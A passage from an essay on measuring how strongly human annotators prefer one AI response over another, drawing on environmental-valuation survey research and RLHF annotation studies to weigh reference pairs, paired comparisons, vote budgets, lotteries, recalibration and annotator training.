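| Video | £6.27 | £10.49 | 0.576 |
| Virtual reality | £7.20 | £12.76 | 0.588 |

Chung uses a different formula for elasticity. The logarithmic formula gives 0.56 and 0.62 from these averages, which is still a fairly strong response.

The experiment doesn't show that video makes people more sensitive to scope, because no group read a plain description. Each person also valued both programmes, and people nearly always pass such internal tests. In the review that Chung cites, 7 of 11 studies of forests found scope insensitivity. Virtual reality added an estimated £0.87 to the difference between the two programmes, but this estimate is imprecise (the interval runs from −£1.65 to £3.38), so virtual reality could have helped substantially.

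The experiment offers some reassurance about hypothetical payments, because people overstated what they would give to each programme by a similar factor, which a developer can remove by rescaling. Half the participants could make real donations, and the hypothetical sums were about five times as high as the real ones. The larger programme received 70–78% more than the smaller one in hypothetical money and 57–73% more in real money. However, the two programmes, at 20% and 50%, are too close together to show what happens with very different gaps.

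A developer could show annotators information they might otherwise miss by highlighting the differences between two responses or describing what would happen to a user who followed each one. The highlighting must not exaggerate trivial differences, and testing either change requires a comparison group of annotators who see the ordinary display.

### Reference pairs of known size

The NOAA panel suggested that the government value a few standard oil spills, from small to large, perhaps using a jury of experts. Respondents to later surveys would say whether, compared with Standard Spill A, they would pay "much more", "more", "about the same", "less" or "much less" to prevent a new spill. They could also say whether the new spill fell between Standard Spills B and C, and which it was closer to. The panel reasoned that market researchers estimate relative demand better than absolute demand.

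Chuenpagdee, Knetsch and Brown (2001), in *Environmental damage schedules*, based a fixed schedule of damages for coastal resources in Thailand on the community's judgements of which losses mattered more. They argued that such schedules save money and make decisions more consistent.

A developer could give all annotators the same reference pairs, such as responses that differ by a spelling error, a wrong date in a history essay or a wrong drug dose. Experts would set each one's value once, and annotators would only have to place each new pair among the reference pairs. Annotators would then not have to choose their own starting points, as they do with sums of money, and would be less likely to grade a limerick only by the standards of limericks.

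*Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes the experiment that provides the strongest evidence against reference items. People judged how many times as bad for society a death from a given cause was as a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another, but the two groups gave almost the same ratios. They rated a death caused by alcohol 0.91 times as bad as the larger loss and 0.89 times as bad as the smaller one, which implies values of $910,000 and $8,900. Across 34 causes of death, the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.94.

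Annotators could ignore the size of a reference pair in the same way. This may happen less when the reference is another improvement shown on the screen rather than an abstract sum of money, and less still when annotators have to place a pair between two references. To test for it, a developer could give one group a small reference and another group a reference that experts value at ten times as much. The second group's ratios should be a tenth of the first group's. If they are about the same, annotators are ignoring the reference's size, and their labels aren't comparable even though they look it.

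### Asking which gap is larger

An annotator can also compare two pairs of responses and say which improvement matters more, which would distinguish the health service from the verse app in the earlier example. Many such choices can produce a numerical scale. The US Forest Service's *The Method of Paired Comparisons* traces the method to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s and describes its use in valuing environmental losses. Two items that people choose about equally often are placed close together on the scale, and an item that almost always beats another is placed further from it. If the items include sums of money, the scale can also give dollar values.

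Like the Bradley-Terry formula, the method works poorly when everyone agrees. Adding intermediate items helps, but the resulting scale still measures how easily people tell two gaps apart. Suppose they distinguish 20 from 10 just as reliably as 2 from 1. Each doubling then counts as one step, and a gap of 1,024 is only ten steps above a gap of 1. A developer who used these steps as training labels would severely compress the gaps. The developer could use reference pairs with gaps of known size to work out how to convert the steps back into gap sizes.

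Researchers could ask annotators how many spelling corrections would be worth as much as one corrected medication dose. The answer would give a ratio directly, but someone who responds weakly to numbers might accept 50 as readily as 500.

### Budgets and lotteries

A fixed budget makes annotators compare many pairs at once. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) tested one on a representative sample of US citizens, who gave their views on ten policies. One group rated how strongly they supported or opposed each policy. A second group did the same and also rated how important each issue was to them. A third group had 100 credits to spend on votes for or against the policies, where casting v votes on one policy used v² credits.

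Each additional vote on a policy costs more than the last, so that people vote in proportion to the strength of their preferences. They do best by buying votes until the next one is no longer worth its price, so someone who cares three times as much about one policy as another should buy about three times as many votes on it. If every vote cost the same, people would do best to spend their entire budget on the policy they cared about most.

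Cavaillé and colleagues then observed whether people acted on their views, for example by donating to a gun-control group or writing to a senator about the minimum wage. Ordinary ratings predicted this reasonably well, the question about importance helped somewhat, and the budget gave the most consistent improvement. Predicting people's actions is better evidence than agreement between two survey questions. But the budget was expected to help partly because people can't exaggerate their support for their party's positions without leaving less for other issues, and annotators comparing two pieces of code have little reason to exaggerate in that way.

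Annotators also can't express very large differences with a budget of 100 credits. Nine votes on one pair and one on another take 82 credits, but a ratio of 30 to 1 would take 901. Someone with ten trivial pairs may also spend as many credits as someone with ten serious ones. Putting the same reference pairs in every batch would reveal this. Cavaillé and colleagues warn that some people find the task too demanding, and that a tight budget may lead people to cut votes at random.

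Credits at least penalize exaggeration. Johnston and colleagues point out that open-ended questions about money, like those behind CardinalPrefs, give people no incentive to answer truthfully.

Lotteries measure the strength of a preference by the risk an annotator will accept. The annotator chooses between a guaranteed spelling correction and a chance p of a medical correction, and the researcher varies p until the two options seem equally good to the annotator. If that happens at p = 1/30, and the annotator maximises expected value, the medical correction is worth 30 times as much to them as the spelling correction.

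People respond weakly to the size of small probabilities, as they did in the study of chlorinated drinking water. An annotator who barely distinguishes a 1 in 30 chance from a 1 in 300 chance will choose between these lotteries almost at random. Lotteries are therefore most promising for gaps that differ by less than about tenfold, because the probabilities aren't tiny.

### Recalibrating each annotator

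If an annotator compresses gaps in a regular way, a developer can try to reverse the compression. The annotator grades test pairs whose gaps experts have already estimated, and the developer fits a curve and inverts it:

s = a × d^E, so d = (s / a)^(1/E)

This correction can recover the relative sizes of the gaps when annotators order them correctly but space them too closely. It can't separate two gaps that both received the top rating, and it magnifies noise. With an elasticity of 0.2, a rating that is 10% too high produces an estimated gap 61% too large.

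The curve is also hard to estimate for one person. Suppose an annotator grades 20 test pairs, half with a gap of 1 and half with a gap of 100, and the logarithms of their answers vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the estimated elasticity is 0.2, the interval around it runs from about 0.1 to 0.3. When this annotator rates their preference in one pair as twice as strong as in another, the best estimate is that the first pair's gap is 32 times as large, but the true ratio could be from about 10 to 700.

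*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) finds a similar limit on a simpler task. It calculates the minimum error in using a given number of test items to distinguish between annotators of two quality levels, and this minimum rises as the levels get closer.

Fitting one curve to the whole team would be more precise, but it would correct only the average compression. A curve based on medical errors may also be wrong for humour. Instead of asking about strength, developers could use the time annotators take to choose. *ResponseRank* cites research that found these times often correlate with differences in value, but longer responses also take longer to read.

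### Training annotators to follow a rule

The remaining option is to teach annotators how to judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid. People learned how the game awards points, then chose between the two short clips in each pair they were shown.

The researchers tried to make these choices follow one of two rules, partial return or regret. Partial return is the number of points the vehicle collects in a clip, while regret is how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. For example, a winning lottery ticket has a higher partial return than a losing one, but buying either counts as a mistake under the regret rule.

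| What the researchers changed | Rule | People in the changed and control groups | Did choices fit the rule better? | Did a reward model learn better from them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's score under the rule | Partial return | 39 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught the rule in the same game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes | No |
| | Regret | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
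| Taught the rule, then switched games | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 and 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 and 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The researchers reworded the question "Which path do you prefer?" to ask about immediate outcomes or about decision-making. In a version of the game with chance events, a new question significantly shifted answers, but towards a different rule from the one they intended.

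Most of the groups were tiny, and some results are hard to reconcile. People who learned partial return followed it more closely, but the reward model learned worse from their choices, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to a technical problem with inferring rewards under that rule. Regret training didn't carry over to the new game, perhaps because the training was tiring. The experiments measured which clip people chose, not how strongly they preferred it, so they are only indirect evidence for training annotators to rate strength.

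Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people expressed their preferences without changing their underlying values. This claim is reasonable in the game, because the researchers had taught everyone the same point values and could compare them with what a reward model recovered. With AI responses, there is often no known set of values to recover. If a developer teaches annotators that any medical error counts 30 times as much as a spelling error, their labels will reflect that ratio whatever they thought before.

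Gregory and colleagues argue that people have strong values but don't hold them as sums of money, so a survey has to help them work out a number. The designer should help people construct a defensible value rather than try to uncover an existing one. They recommend dividing a complicated judgement into parts and combining the answers. An annotator might estimate separately how likely a user is to follow bad advice, how much harm it would do and how many users would see it. Multiplying the three estimates would avoid people's tendency to add them, and would restore lost information if the annotator can estimate each part well.

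The developer's formula still depends on someone's decision about how to weigh physical harm against a dull joke. For drug doses, a formula that pharmacists have checked is probably better than an untrained annotator's impression, but for humour, training could replace the taste the developer wanted to learn about. To measure how much it has done so, the developer can keep an untrained group and compare its labels with the trained group's. Where the labels differ, high agreement among the trained annotators shows that they learned the formula, and the developer needs other evidence that the formula is right.
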